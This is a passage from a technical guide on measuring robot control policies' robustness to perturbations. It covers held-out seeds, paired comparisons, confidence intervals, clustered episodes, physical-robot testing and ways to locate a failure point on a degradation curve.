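The same goes for whole policies. Wang and colleagues left one of three training seeds out of a follow-up comparison after its success in practice had fallen from 58% to 10% while its validation score stayed at 65%. They recorded the exclusion and the reason, so a reader can allow for it. But a robustness study should keep a policy that collapses in its results, because the collapse is part of what the study measures. Every policy should also run at every perturbation level, even after it first scores zero, because success sometimes rises again. A tester can then add episodes near the levels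 where success drops sharply.

The saved file should have one row per episode, with the policy, its training seed, the perturbation level, the evaluation and perturbation seeds, the outcome, the finishing time and the kind of failure. The paired comparisons below depend on knowing whether two policies fail from the same starting states, which totals alone can't show.

### What "held out" has to mean

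An evaluation seed is held out if nobody used it to train the policy, tune its settings, decide when to stop training or choose the checkpoint. A pilot run to find suitable perturbation levels should also use its own seeds.

Evaluating policies on held-out seeds was not standard in reinforcement learning when Zhang and colleagues published their 2018 study of overfitting in continuous control. They pointed out that all the randomness in a simulator comes from its seed, so the only way to separate training from testing is to separate the seeds. They credit a grid-world study from the same year with the same proposal. In their experiments, each seed fixed a starting state. They reserved 100 seeds for testing, trained agents on between 1 and 100 other seeds, and averaged the results over five runs. They measured overfitting as the average return on the training seeds minus the average return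 on the test seeds.

In the Thrower task, a simulated arm throws an object into a goal box whose position depends on the seed. The table gives the average return over the 100 test seeds for agents trained on different numbers of starting states, with and without Gaussian noise on the observations. Values closer to zero are better.

| Noise variance | 1 state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 100 states |
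|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no noise) | −99.1 | −74.4 | −52.3 | −52.7 | −49.8 |
| 0.1 | −106.0 | −84.8 | −69.0 | −72.6 | −64.2 |
| 0.2 | −114.8 | −100.0 | −106.3 | −103.0 | −93.7 |

Without noise, agents trained on 100 starting states are only 2.5 points ahead of those trained on five, but at the highest noise level they are 12.6 points ahead. A test without noise may therefore miss a weakness caused by too little variety in training, although the table doesn't show the spread between runs, so some of the gap could be chance. The number of starting states needed also depends on the task. About ten were enough for a simple two-link pendulum, while agents trained on a version of Thrower with five goal boxes still overfit with 100.

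An agent that meets a new random starting state in every training episode has little opportunity to memorize them. The risk of memorization is greatest when a benchmark has a short, fixed list of starting states. Wang and colleagues examined a released robot policy that its developers had trained by reinforcement learning on the benchmark's test states, 50 per task. It succeeded in 87.4% of episodes from those states and in 76.0% of 500 episodes from fresh ones, a drop of 11.4 points. Before this training, the policy had scored 14.6% on the test states and 20.0% on the fresh ones, so the fresh states were, if anything, easier. Wang and colleagues add this 5.4-point gap to the 11.4-point drop and attribute 16.8 points of the reported score to training on the test states, with a 95% interval from 9.8 to 23.4. This assumes that the fresh states would be easier by the same number of points for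 a policy that usually succeeds as for one that usually fails, which is doubtful, so the 11.4-point drop is the more cautious figure.

To avoid the problem in their own experiments, they drew the starting states for each purpose from separate ranges of seeds:

| Set | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 64 states per training block, 8 attempts each | Training |
| Gate | 200 episodes, new states every round | Accepting or rejecting an updated policy |
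| Audit | 200 episodes | Monitoring, with no effect on selection |
| Fresh test | 1,000 episodes | The final result only |

The gate states change every round because repeated selection on the same 200 states would gradually favor policies that happen to do well on them. Separate seed ranges for training and evaluation also prevent a common mistake in parallel training. A program with training seed 0 and 64 parallel simulators may give the simulators seeds 0 to 63, so a tester who then evaluates on seeds 1 to 100 reuses seeds 1 to 63.

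Tuning can also overfit to seeds, including those used for training runs. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) compared automatic tuning methods by choosing settings on some seeds and training with those settings on five others. On the two-link pendulum, one method's best settings performed more than four times worse on the new seeds.

### Pairing the episodes

Some starting states are harder than others, so a policy tested on an easy set can look better than one tested on a hard set even if it isn't. The remedy is to run every policy at every perturbation level from the same starting states, with the same perturbation draws, and compare the outcomes pair by pair.

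Let $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ be the outcomes of two policies in the same test case, 1 for success and 0 for failure, with success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$. Over $n$ independent cases, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_A - \hat p_B) = \frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_A, Y_B)}{n}.$$

Testing policies A and B on the same cases usually reduces the variance of the difference between their success rates. A start that is hard for one policy tends to be hard for the other, so their outcomes usually have positive covariance, whereas the covariance is zero when the cases are drawn separately. If only A succeeds in a share $b$ of the $n$ shared cases and only B in a share $c$, the variance estimated from the saved outcomes is about $(b + c - (b-c)^2)/n$.

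How much pairing helps varies a lot. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of real robot arms that learn from human demonstrations and corrections, compared two ways of collecting training data on a marker-insertion task. In 300 pairs of episodes, pooled over several rounds of training, the new method's policies succeeded 138 times and the old method's 103 times. In 78 pairs only the new method's policy succeeded, and in 43 only the old method's did. The formula gives a standard error of 3.6 percentage points for the difference, compared with 4.0 if the starts had been unrelated. Pairing therefore gave the same precision as running about 22% more unpaired episodes, a modest but useful gain on a real robot.

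In simulation, the gain from pairing can be much larger, especially between two mild perturbation levels for the same policy, where most outcomes stay the same. When Cui and colleagues moved the camera that NORA does not use, only 30 of 2,000 outcomes changed, so the standard error of the paired difference is about 0.27 percentage points. With two independent sets of 2,000 episodes, it would be about 1.2 points.

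For noise that scales with magnitude, the tester can draw one set of standard random numbers per episode and multiply it by each level's magnitude. The episode at level 0.2 then gets exactly twice the noise it got at 0.1. Pairing makes the differences between levels more precise, but not the success rates themselves. Errors at different levels become correlated, so if the 100 shared starts happen to be hard, the whole curve sits too low, and a reader can't tell this from its smooth shape.

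McNemar's exact test for paired outcomes ignores pairs in which both policies succeeded or both failed, and checks whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split among the rest. For a split of 78 to 43, *Mulligan* gives a p-value of 0.0019. With few pairs, different methods can lead to different conclusions, and the exact test is the safer one to rely on. On a cable-routing task with 50 pairs, one policy succeeded 17 times and another 9 times. Resampling the pairs gave an interval of 2 to 30 points, which excludes zero, but the exact test gave a p-value of 0.077.

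#### When the pairing breaks

Pairing assumes that the same seeds recreate the same conditions, but they do not always. A simulator on a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the resulting rounding differences grow when objects touch. Pairing also fails when the policy and environment share a single random seed, as with the two networks of different sizes described earlier. Different machines can give different results from the same seed, so Wang and colleagues form pairs only within one computing platform. Even when the seeds do recreate the same conditions, two policies soon reach different states, so the same sensor error at step 40 may cause only one of them to fail.

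Random mismatches like these don't bias the average difference. They weaken the correlation, and the variance computed from the saved outcomes reflects that. A systematic mismatch, such as running all of one policy's episodes on a different machine, is more serious.

Mismatches do distort counts of episodes whose outcomes changed. Zhang and colleagues report the share of episodes that succeeded in the original scene and failed in the changed one. For NORA, where the camera shift could not have had an effect, this calculation would attribute 13 failures to the camera, even though 17 other episodes changed from failure to success. Repeating the evaluation in the original scene shows how many outcomes change by chance.

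### How precise is a success rate?

The usual 95% confidence interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable at the top and bottom of a degradation curve, where the success rate is near 1 or 0. After 20 successes in 20 episodes, the interval has zero width, which would mean the policy never fails. Resampling the episodes also gives zero width, because every resample contains 20 successes.

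The Wilson interval avoids this. It keeps every true rate $p$ for which the observed rate $\hat p$ lies within $z$ standard errors, computing the standard error from $p$ instead of $\hat p$. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the two endpoints, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study of automated robot training, writes as

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

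with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. For 78 successes in 100 episodes, $\hat p = 0.78$ and the formula becomes

$$\frac{0.7992 \pm 0.0834}{1.0384},$$

or 0.69 to 0.85. At the same rate with only 20 episodes, the interval is 0.56 to 0.91, more than twice as wide. (Twenty episodes can't give exactly 78%. The nearest result, 16 successes, gives 0.58 to 0.92.) With 20 successes in 20, the interval runs from 0.84 to 1.

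*AnyRank* (2026), which proposes a method for ranking robot policies, says that evaluations on real hardware usually run 20 to 30 episodes. It warns that chance can easily reverse the order of two policies with similar success rates. For example, if two policies have true success rates of 75% and 65% and each runs 25 unpaired episodes, the worse one comes out ahead about 18% of the time.

### Episodes from the same task are not independent

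The Wilson interval treats episodes as independent. In a test with several tasks, they usually aren't, because a policy that fails one episode of a difficult task will probably fail others. If each task has $m$ episodes and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the success rate is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

With ten tasks, 50 episodes per task and a correlation of 0.1, the factor in brackets is 5.9, so the 500 episodes give about as much information as 85 independent ones. Running ten times as many episodes of the same tasks raises that only to 98, while adding tasks would raise it much more.

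In Cui and colleagues' evaluation at severity 3, eight models succeeded in 76.7% of 168,000 episodes. The 95% interval is 74.2% to 78.9% when the task is the unit of analysis. Treating every episode as independent would narrow it to 76.5% to 76.9%, about a twelfth of the width. The 168,000 episodes therefore give about as much precision as 1,200 independent ones.

They computed the wider interval with a *cluster bootstrap*. From each suite of ten tasks, the program draws ten at random with replacement, so one task may appear twice and another not at all. It keeps all the episodes of each drawn task together and recomputes the success rate. It repeats this 5,000 times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the recomputed rates.

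The draws must preserve the pairing. Within a suite, Cui and colleagues use the same drawn tasks for every model, type of perturbation and level. The leading model on one suite came first in 99% of these shared draws, but in only 83% when they drew tasks separately for each model. The separate draws reintroduced differences in task difficulty that the experiment had removed.

Ten tasks is a small number for this method, and Cui and colleagues say they haven't checked whether their intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. The right unit also depends on the claim. The wide interval allows for chance in the benchmark's choice of tasks. This matters for claims about other tasks of the same kind, but not for claims about these 40 alone.

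Episodes can also be clustered in a sweep on a single task. Chen and colleagues test five policies per method, each on 20 episodes per condition, with the same evaluation seed. That gives 100 episodes per method in each condition, but only 20 different starting states if the seed reproduces the same starts. Resampling whole starting states, keeping all five policies' episodes from each state together, accounts for this clustering. None of these intervals includes the variation between training seeds, which has to be handled separately.

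### Testing on physical robots

A physical robot never repeats an episode exactly, and conditions drift. In tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a shirt-folding policy trained on demonstrations succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements of the shirt. After the lab was reorganized, the policy failed all 8 attempts from the same four arrangements. If nothing relevant had changed, a split this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. If the researchers had tested one policy before the reorganization and another after it, they would have mistaken the effect of the reorganization for a difference between the policies.

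They therefore recommend alternating the policies within one session. The levels in a sweep need to be alternated too. If the tester runs the nominal condition in the morning and the strongest disturbance in the afternoon, the effect of warmer motors or different lighting can be mistaken for an effect of disturbance magnitude. Running every level once in random order, then repeating, spreads this drift across all levels.

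The mix of starting states can also change a policy's measured success rate. Two shirt-folding policies had similar success rates, 72% and 80%, but both always succeeded from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from another, so an uneven mix could have made either one look much better. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest using marks on the table, or a transparent overlay of an earlier camera image, to put objects back in the same place. *Mulligan* used 50 shared starting states spread evenly over the workspace and alternated between the competing policies in one session.

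The person scoring the attempts should not know which policy is running, as in *Mulligan*'s tests. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also want the scorer to be someone other than the demonstrator, because the demonstrator knows how to set up the scene so that the robot does well. The perturbation level is easy to hide from the scorer when software adds the noise or delay, but impossible to hide when someone shoves the robot. In that case, a second person can score a video that leaves out the shove, or at least apply a criterion fixed in advance.

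Finally, the scorer should record how each attempt failed by answering a list of yes-or-no questions written beforehand. One of the policies that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested on flipping and serving a pancake succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts. It picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, and 18 of its 19 failures came when it then tried to lift the pancake. In a sweep, the scorer can use these answers to tell whether a stronger disturbance causes more of the same failures or a new kind. For example, a robot's success rate may fall smoothly as noise increases, even though it has two different problems: dropping objects at one noise level and failing to find them at the next.

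## Locating the failure point on a degradation curve

A sweep ends with a count of successes at each level, and most readers want a single number from it. Several rules turn the counts into a failure point, and they can disagree about the same policy. Take an invented policy that ran 100 episodes at each of six magnitudes of sensor noise:

| Magnitude | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
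| Successes in 100 | 97 | 96 | 93 | 78 | 31 | 4 |
| 95% Wilson interval | 92–99% | 90–98% | 86–97% | 69–85% | 23–41% | 2–10% |

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Last level with at least 80% success | 4 |
| Last level with at least 90% of the nominal success rate | 4 |
| 50% crossing, by interpolation | 7.2 |
| Midpoint of a fitted logistic curve | 7.3 |
| Normalized area under the curve, range 0 to 10 | 0.70 |
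| Normalized area under the curve, range 0 to 20 | 0.35 |

### The last level that passes

The simplest rule is to set a success threshold and take the last level at which the policy meets it as the failure point. With a threshold of 80% success, the failure point is level 4. A relative threshold of 90% of the nominal success rate is 87.3% for this policy and also gives level 4.

At magnitude 6 the policy missed the 80% bar by two episodes. This is well within sampling error, since a policy with a true success rate of exactly 80% would score 78 or lower in about 35% of such tests. Two more successes would have moved the failure point from 4 to 6, because the rule can only choose among the tested magnitudes. The 80% point lies between 4 and 8, since the interval at 4 is entirely above 80% and the interval at 8 is entirely below it. The failure point under the relative bar is even less certain,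 because the interval at magnitude 4 extends below the 87.3% bar and the nominal rate used to set that bar is an estimate.

A stricter version of the rule counts a level as passed only if the whole confidence interval meets the threshold. GS and colleagues accept a policy only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is at most 5%. Their TRPO-Lag car failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes without noise, and they rejected it because the upper bound was 5.1%. This rule protects customers from policies that pass by luck, but it also makes the failure point depend on the number of episodes, so a tester can raise a policy's reported tolerance just by running more of them.

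### Interpolating the 50% crossing

Drawing a straight line between the two levels around 50% gives

$$m_{50} = 6 + 2 \times \frac{0.78 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.31} \approx 7.2.$$

The decimal place in the estimated crossing comes from interpolating linearly between 6 and 8. If success only falls as magnitude increases, the data place the crossing between those two levels, but a sudden drop just after 6 would fit the data as well as one just before 8. Narrowing that range requires testing a level between 6 and 8, rather than running more episodes at either one.

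In GS and colleagues' tests of a car trained with PPO, the success rate fell from 80.5% without observation noise to 25.5% at a noise intensity of 0.05, and they tested nothing in between. Linear interpolation puts the drop below 50% at an intensity of 0.028. Even with 10,000 episodes per level, the true crossing could be almost anywhere between 0 and 0.05.

When the nominal rate is low, it matters whether "50%" means a success rate of 50% or half the nominal rate. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026), a study of imitation learning, added random errors to the actions of a frozen cube-stacking policy and ran 50 episodes per level:

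| Error size | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| 0.001 | 64% |
| 0.003 | 42% |
| 0.005 | 24% |
| 0.01 | 14% |
| 0.02 and 0.05 | 0% |

By interpolation, the success rate falls to 50% at an error of about 0.0023 and to half its nominal value at about 0.0037, which is 60% higher. An 80% threshold gives no failure point because the policy misses it even without perturbation. A threshold at 90% of the nominal rate is 64.8%, and the policy already falls short of it at the smallest error, by less than one episode.

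### The area under the curve

Some testers avoid choosing a bar by averaging success over the whole range. Metafine's *Perception*, a guide to a robot-testing tool, rescales the magnitude so that 0 is no perturbation and 1 is the strongest tested, then takes the area under the success curve. It uses six levels by default. For the invented policy, joining the points with straight lines gives

$$\frac{2}{10}\left(\frac{0.97}{2} + 0.96 + 0.93 + 0.78 + 0.31 + \frac{0.04}{2}\right) \approx 0.70.$$

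Suppose the tester extends the sweep to magnitude 20 and the policy fails every extra episode. The area drops to 0.35, although the policy has not changed. Normalized areas are comparable between policies swept over the same range. The Metafine guide describes them as comparable across kinds of disturbance too, but a comparison between lighting and camera angle mostly reflects where the tester chose to stop each sweep.

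Not dividing by the range removes most of the problem. The area in the original units is 6.97 for the short sweep and 7.01 for the long one. If every episode has its own breaking magnitude, below which it succeeds and above which it fails, this area is the average breaking magnitude. The sweep still has to continue until success is close to zero.

The area also gives little information about the curve's shape. A policy that succeeds in 70% of episodes at every magnitude has the same normalized area as the invented example, but its curve has no cliff. Metafine warns that a high area can hide a cliff at the end of the range and recommends looking at the individual points.

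### Fitting a logistic curve

Psychologists face a similar problem when they measure how strong a signal must be for people to detect it. They fit an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers and read a threshold from it. For a success rate that falls with magnitude, the logistic version is

$$p(m) = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma-\lambda}{1 + e^{(m-\alpha)/\beta}}.$$

The upper limit, $1-\lambda$, is the success rate at very small magnitudes, and the lower limit, $\gamma$, is what remains at very large ones. The midpoint $\alpha$ locates the cliff and $\beta$ sets its width. With $k_i$ successes in $n_i$ episodes at level $m_i$, the best-fitting curve is the one that maximizes

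$$\sum_i \Big[k_i \log p(m_i) + (n_i - k_i)\log\big(1-p(m_i)\big)\Big].$$

For the invented policy, this gives an upper limit of 96.4%, a lower limit of zero, a midpoint of 7.29 and a $\beta$ of 0.91. The fitted curve passes within one percentage point of all six observed rates.

At the midpoint, success is 48%, halfway between the two limits. The slope there is $-(1-\gamma-\lambda)/(4\beta)$, a loss of about 27 percentage points per unit of magnitude. Success falls from 90% to 10% of the upper limit over about 4 units.

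The midpoint measures where a policy loses half of its original success rate, so a weak policy can have a high midpoint. If the invented policy had an upper limit of 70% and the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, its midpoint would still be 7.3, but its success rate would cross 50% at 6.5. Nicholson (2020), in *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models*, fitted logistic curves to image models that recognize pedestrians across camera views. A general-purpose network appeared very robust on several tests because it had little accuracy to lose. Nicholson therefore recommends reading the threshold together with the unperturbed accuracy.

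#### Why the limits matter

Many people fit a logistic curve that runs from 100% to 0%. On the invented data, this moves the midpoint from 7.3 to 7.0, reduces the slope from 27 to 20 points per unit, and predicts 69% success at magnitude 6, where the policy achieved 78%. A curve with a fixed upper limit of 100% can only account for the few failures at magnitudes 0 and 2 by starting its decline earlier. *Stereoscopic Vision in the Absence of the Lateral Occipital Cortex* reports the same problem in human vision data, where leaving out a 1% allowance for lapses made a few of the fitted curves artificially wide.

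The lower limit is harder to estimate because the sweep has to continue well past the steep drop in success. The 4% success rate at magnitude 10 could be a floor or a point on a curve that is still falling. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* makes the same distinction at the other end of the curve, where errors on the easiest stimuli tested don't prove that performance has leveled off, because the range of stimuli may be too narrow. If the task can't be completed by luck, it is reasonable to fix the lower limit at zero.

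*Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry* fits both limits of the curve but restricts the false-positive rate to 0 to 5% and the lapse rate $\lambda$ to 0 to 1%. Those ranges make sense for people pressing a button when they see a light. A robot policy that fails 20% of its unperturbed episodes needs a much wider range for $\lambda$.

#### How precise the midpoint is

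The uncertainty of a crossing depends on how steep the curve is there. Roughly,

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat m) \approx \frac{\mathrm{SE}(\hat p)}{|p'(m)|}.$$

With 100 episodes near the 50% crossing, the success rate has a standard error of 5 points and the curve falls by 27 points per unit, so the crossing has a standard error of about 0.19. The same curve crosses 95% at about 3.5, where it falls by less than 2 points per unit, and the standard error of that crossing is about 1.4. An engineer who needs 95% success therefore needs the crossing that is harder to locate. The 95% point can be read off the fitted curve, but a small error in the curve's upper limit moves it a long way.

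A bootstrap gives an interval for the midpoint:

1. Fit the curve to the observed counts.
2. At each level, simulate 100 episodes with the fitted success rate.
3. Refit the curve to the simulated counts and record its midpoint.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the midpoints.

*Stereoscopic Vision* did this 10,000 times. For the invented policy, the standard error of the midpoint is about 0.15, so the interval is roughly 7.0 to 7.6.

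Step 2 treats the levels as independent. If every level used the same 100 starting states, the tester should instead resample the starting states, keeping each state's results at all six levels together, and refit. Some refits may have no crossing within the tested range, and discarding them would make the interval too narrow. With either method, the interval reflects only chance variation in this one policy's test episodes, so a retrained policy's failure point could fall well outside it.

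### When the curve has no clear failure point

Success sometimes rises again as a disturbance gets stronger. In Cui and colleagues' tests of robot-arm policies trained on demonstrations, a policy called π0 succeeded in 93.4%, 85.2%, 65.0%, 43.8% and 48.0% of episodes on one suite as the camera moved farther from its usual position. The final rise is about 1.3 standard errors if the 500 episodes per level are independent, so it could easily be chance. Across 304 combinations of model, suite and disturbance, excluding control rate, they found 222 in which success never rose from one level to the next. In none of the 304 did success at the harshest level exceed success at the mildest by more than 1.2 percentage points. A falling curve is therefore a fair model for most of these sweeps, despite small reversals. A large reversal that recurs when the test is repeated needs an explanation. It also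 calls for a rule that makes everyone pick the same crossing, such as the one Cui and colleagues use, "the last level passed before the first failure".

Some curves level off above zero. In *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated walker's return fell from about 2,000 to 500 under attack and stayed there however strong the attack became. The midpoint between those limits is 1,250, while half of the nominal return is 1,000. A fitted curve forced down to zero would match neither point. Success-rate curves that level off above zero also have this problem, and if they level off above 50%, they have no 50% crossing.

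If a policy's success rate is already at its floor at the mildest perturbation level, there is no curve to fit. *Deficits in the pitch sensitivity of cochlear-implanted children speaking English or Mandarin*, a hearing study, did not fit a curve when a child's answers were no better than chance. The equivalent in a sweep is to report that the failure point lies below the first level and to test smaller perturbations.

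If a policy passes every level tested, the sweep gives only a lower bound on its failure point. Had the invented policy's sweep stopped at magnitude 4, the correct report would be "above 4". Fitting software may still return a specific estimate. *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* (2024) used a Bayesian fit that assumes the midpoint is probably inside the tested range, and at most half the range's width beyond it. This is reasonable if the tester chose the range to contain the cliff, but when the data contain no cliff, the estimate comes mostly from the assumption.

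The drop in success may also be asymmetric. A logistic curve enters its steep part as gradually as it leaves it, while a real policy's success rate may stay high over much of the sweep and then fall abruptly. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) fitted the rising error of networks under noise with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve that is steepest about 37% of the way up rather than halfway. Six levels, with only two on the steep part, are rarely enough to distinguish the two shapes, so the interpolated crossing is a useful check on both. If it differs from the fitted crossing by more than the bootstrap interval, the tester should look at the plot before trusting either.

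### How the criterion changes the answer

Cui and colleagues report tolerances under an absolute criterion, which requires 80% success, and a relative one, which requires 90% of the model's nominal success rate. The table gives some of their results, with the absolute criterion first in each pair. OFT-Plus has the same design as OpenVLA-OFT, with extra training on altered images.

| Model | Nominal | Camera position | Direction of commanded motion | Position of robot base | Size of gripper pads |
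|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 10° / 10° | 10° / 5° | 5 cm / 2 cm | ≥25% / 15% |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0% | 20° / 10° | 5° / 5° | 2 cm / 1 cm | 20% / 15% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6% | 10° / 5° | 5° / 5° | 2 cm / 1 cm | 20% / 15% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | <5° / <5° | ≥25° / ≥25° | 10 cm / 5 cm | 15% / 10% |
| MolmoAct | 84.5% | <5° / <5° | 2° / 5° | 1 cm / 2 cm | 10% / 15% |
| NORA | 83.8% | <5° / <5° | 2° / 2° | 1 cm / 1 cm | 10% / 10% |

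The symbol ≥ marks a model that passed the harshest level, and < marks one that failed the mildest. For models with a nominal rate near 97%, the relative threshold is about 87%, which is stricter than the absolute one, so their tolerances shrink. MolmoAct's relative threshold is 76%, so its tolerances grow.

When the robot base is moved, the choice of criterion changes which policy ranks as more tolerant. Under the absolute criterion, OpenVLA-OFT tolerates 2 cm and MolmoAct 1 cm. Under the relative criterion, OpenVLA-OFT tolerates 1 cm and MolmoAct 2 cm. At 2 cm, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeds more often than MolmoAct, but it fails the relative criterion because it has lost a larger share of its higher starting success rate. Someone buying a robot would care about the absolute success rate, while someone studying what makes a policy sensitive would prefer the relative loss.

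In about a quarter of the cells in the full table, the success rate that decided the result was within two percentage points of the bar. Cui and colleagues mark these cells with an asterisk, and both of the 2 cm results in the reversal have one. Because the ladder is coarse, a change of one or two points in OFT-Plus's success rate could change its wrist-camera tolerance by a factor of two.

#### Where harm begins

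Sometimes the tester wants to know the largest magnitude that does no real harm, which may be far below the cliff. Finding no significant difference from nominal isn't enough, because a small test rarely finds one. Cui and colleagues instead use a *non-inferiority test*, which requires evidence that any loss is acceptably small. They set the acceptable loss in advance at up to 5% of nominal success. They then resample the tasks to get a 95% interval for the ratio of perturbed to nominal success, and a level passes only if the whole interval is above 0.95.

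Averaged over eight models and all types of perturbation, level 1 passes with a ratio of 0.981 (interval 0.978 to 0.984), and level 2 fails with a ratio of 0.907 (interval 0.896 to 0.916). The level-1 interval excludes 1, so even the mildest perturbations reduce success, but by less than the margin. Level 2 would also narrowly fail with a 10% margin. These results hold only for the average, since X-VLA lost most of its success on one suite at the mildest camera shift.

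The test needs more data than people usually have. The invented policy had only one fewer success at magnitude 2 than at magnitude 0, but with 100 unpaired episodes at each, the interval for the ratio runs from about 0.94 to 1.04, so magnitude 2 fails the test. At the same success rates, about 170 episodes per magnitude would be enough to pass, and running both magnitudes from the same starting states could reduce that number.

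### Different shapes behind the same score

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven pretrained robot-arm policies on the LIBERO tasks under 22 kinds of perturbation, each at three levels with 200 episodes per level. They divided every success rate by the policy's nominal rate. The resulting curves take several shapes that a single failure point can't describe.

| Perturbation | Policy | Mild | Medium | Strong |
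|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | OpenVLA-OFT | 60.5% | 28.6% | 2.2% |
| Motion blur | π0.5 | 67.0% | 35.6% | 0.5% |
| Motion blur | TBD-VLA | about 68% | about 68% | about 68% |
| Distracting instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.5% | near 0 | near 0 |
| Distracting instructions | AVA-VLA | 1.6% | near 0 | near 0 |

The three policies in the table perform similarly under mild blur. The three blur levels spread each pixel over 5, 9 and 15 pixels. By interpolation, OpenVLA-OFT falls to half its nominal success rate at about 6.3 pixels and π0.5 at about 7.2, while TBD-VLA stays above half at all three levels. If failure is instead defined as falling below 90% of the nominal rate, all three policies fail at the mildest level, so this threshold doesn't distinguish them.

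TBD-VLA's flat curve is odd because the mildest blur reduces its success rate by a third, yet tripling the blur reduces it no further. The policy may depend on fine detail that any blur destroys, or the code that applies the blur may also change something else. Running that code with zero blur would show which explanation is right.

The instruction test adds one, two or three irrelevant clauses to the command. One clause, the smallest amount the test can add, is enough to make OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA fail. The other five policies stay between about 60% and 73% of their nominal success rates. Delayed actions produce the most ordinary curves, with all seven policies getting worse as the delay grows from one step to five and ending between 15.7% and 44.5% of nominal.

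When the arm's position readings go missing, the success rates of three policies fall to 7% or less at the strongest level, while those of the other four hardly change. The kind of disturbance changes between levels, although the drop looks like a cliff at the end of the range. At the mild level, the software repeats the previous reading in 10% of steps. At the two stronger levels, it replaces readings with zeros, in 50% and then 100% of steps. A zero can be much more misleading than a slightly old position, so a failure point interpolated between the first two levels would have no clear meaning.

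Chen, Li and colleagues also found small reversals, and point out that one changed outcome moves the success rate by half a percentage point. They suggest comparing the paired episodes to find which tasks cause a reversal. Very strong disturbances reduce every policy's success rate to near zero, which makes it hard to tell which policy is better. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, for example, storing the agents' weights at very low precision cut success rates on a web-shopping task to single digits.

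### Putting more episodes near the cliff

Episodes at magnitudes where a policy always succeeds or always fails add little information about where it breaks down. Suppose a tester can run 300 more episodes on the invented policy. Spreading them evenly over the six levels would reduce the standard error of the midpoint from 0.15 to about 0.13. Running 100 each at magnitudes 6.5, 7 and 7.5 would reduce it to about 0.095. An even spread would need about 1,600 episodes in total to reach the same precision. The new levels also narrow the bracket around the crossing, so the result depends less on the assumed shape of the curve.

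Perception researchers automate this choice. *Learning to Observe* (2019) describes QUEST, a procedure that picks each new stimulus where the threshold most probably lies. A simulator can run hundreds of episodes at once, so testing in two or three batches is usually simpler than picking one level at a time.

#### Two-stage sampling in ROBOGATE

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, applied two-stage sampling to a simulated robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. The controller was a script and involved no learning, so the failure points describe that script and the gripper. Eight conditions varied together, including friction, the object's mass and size, and errors in the joint positions. The procedure was:

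1. Run 10,000 episodes spread evenly over the whole range of conditions.
2. Divide the range of each continuous condition into ten bins and compute the success rate in each bin.
3. Keep the bins with success rates between 30% and 70%, and take the region where these ranges overlap for all conditions.
4. Run 10,000 more episodes in that region, with 30% of them at low friction and high mass, where success seemed to fall fastest.

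Kim then estimated where success crosses 50% for each condition and bootstrapped the result 1,000 times. Success crosses 50% at a friction coefficient of 0.492 (95% interval 0.450 to 0.545) and at a mass of 0.422 kg (95% interval 0.097 to 0.747 kg). The same 20,000 episodes therefore locate the friction threshold to within about 10%, but the mass threshold only to within about 77%.

The difference comes mostly from the slopes of the two curves. Success rises from below 10% to above 70% as friction increases, so the friction curve crosses 50% steeply. Success falls only from about 50% for the lightest objects to about 20% for heavy ones. Because this mass curve starts close to 50% and declines gently, a slight change in the success rate moves its crossing a long way.

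Mass and friction also interact, since a heavy object needs a better grip. Kim fitted a logistic model to both and obtained a boundary for 50% success, with friction $\mu$ as a function of mass $m$ in kilograms:

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419m}{3.691 - 1.400m}.$$

A 0.1 kg object needs a friction coefficient of 0.43, and a 1 kg object needs 0.82. (Kim's text gives 0.62 for the 1 kg object, which doesn't match the equation.) The mass at which this controller fails therefore depends on friction, and the threshold of 0.422 kg is an average over the friction values the tests happened to include.

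The two-stage design also affects that average. The controller succeeded in 33.3% of the first 10,000 episodes and 63.9% of the second, and Kim computed the thresholds from both sets together. Adding more episodes from the second region would raise the average success at a given mass and could move the 50% crossing without any change in the controller. A sweep over one disturbance avoids this if everything else keeps the same distribution at every level. With several disturbances, the tester has to reweight the episodes to match the conditions of interest or report the whole boundary.

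The evidence that the second stage helped is weak. Kim's failure-prediction model improved from 0.754 to 0.780 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it had twice as much data. Only 31.1% of the second-stage episodes fell in the 30–70% zone, fewer than the roughly 40% Kim expected. A fair test would compare the model with one trained on 20,000 uniformly sampled episodes.

#### Level-set methods

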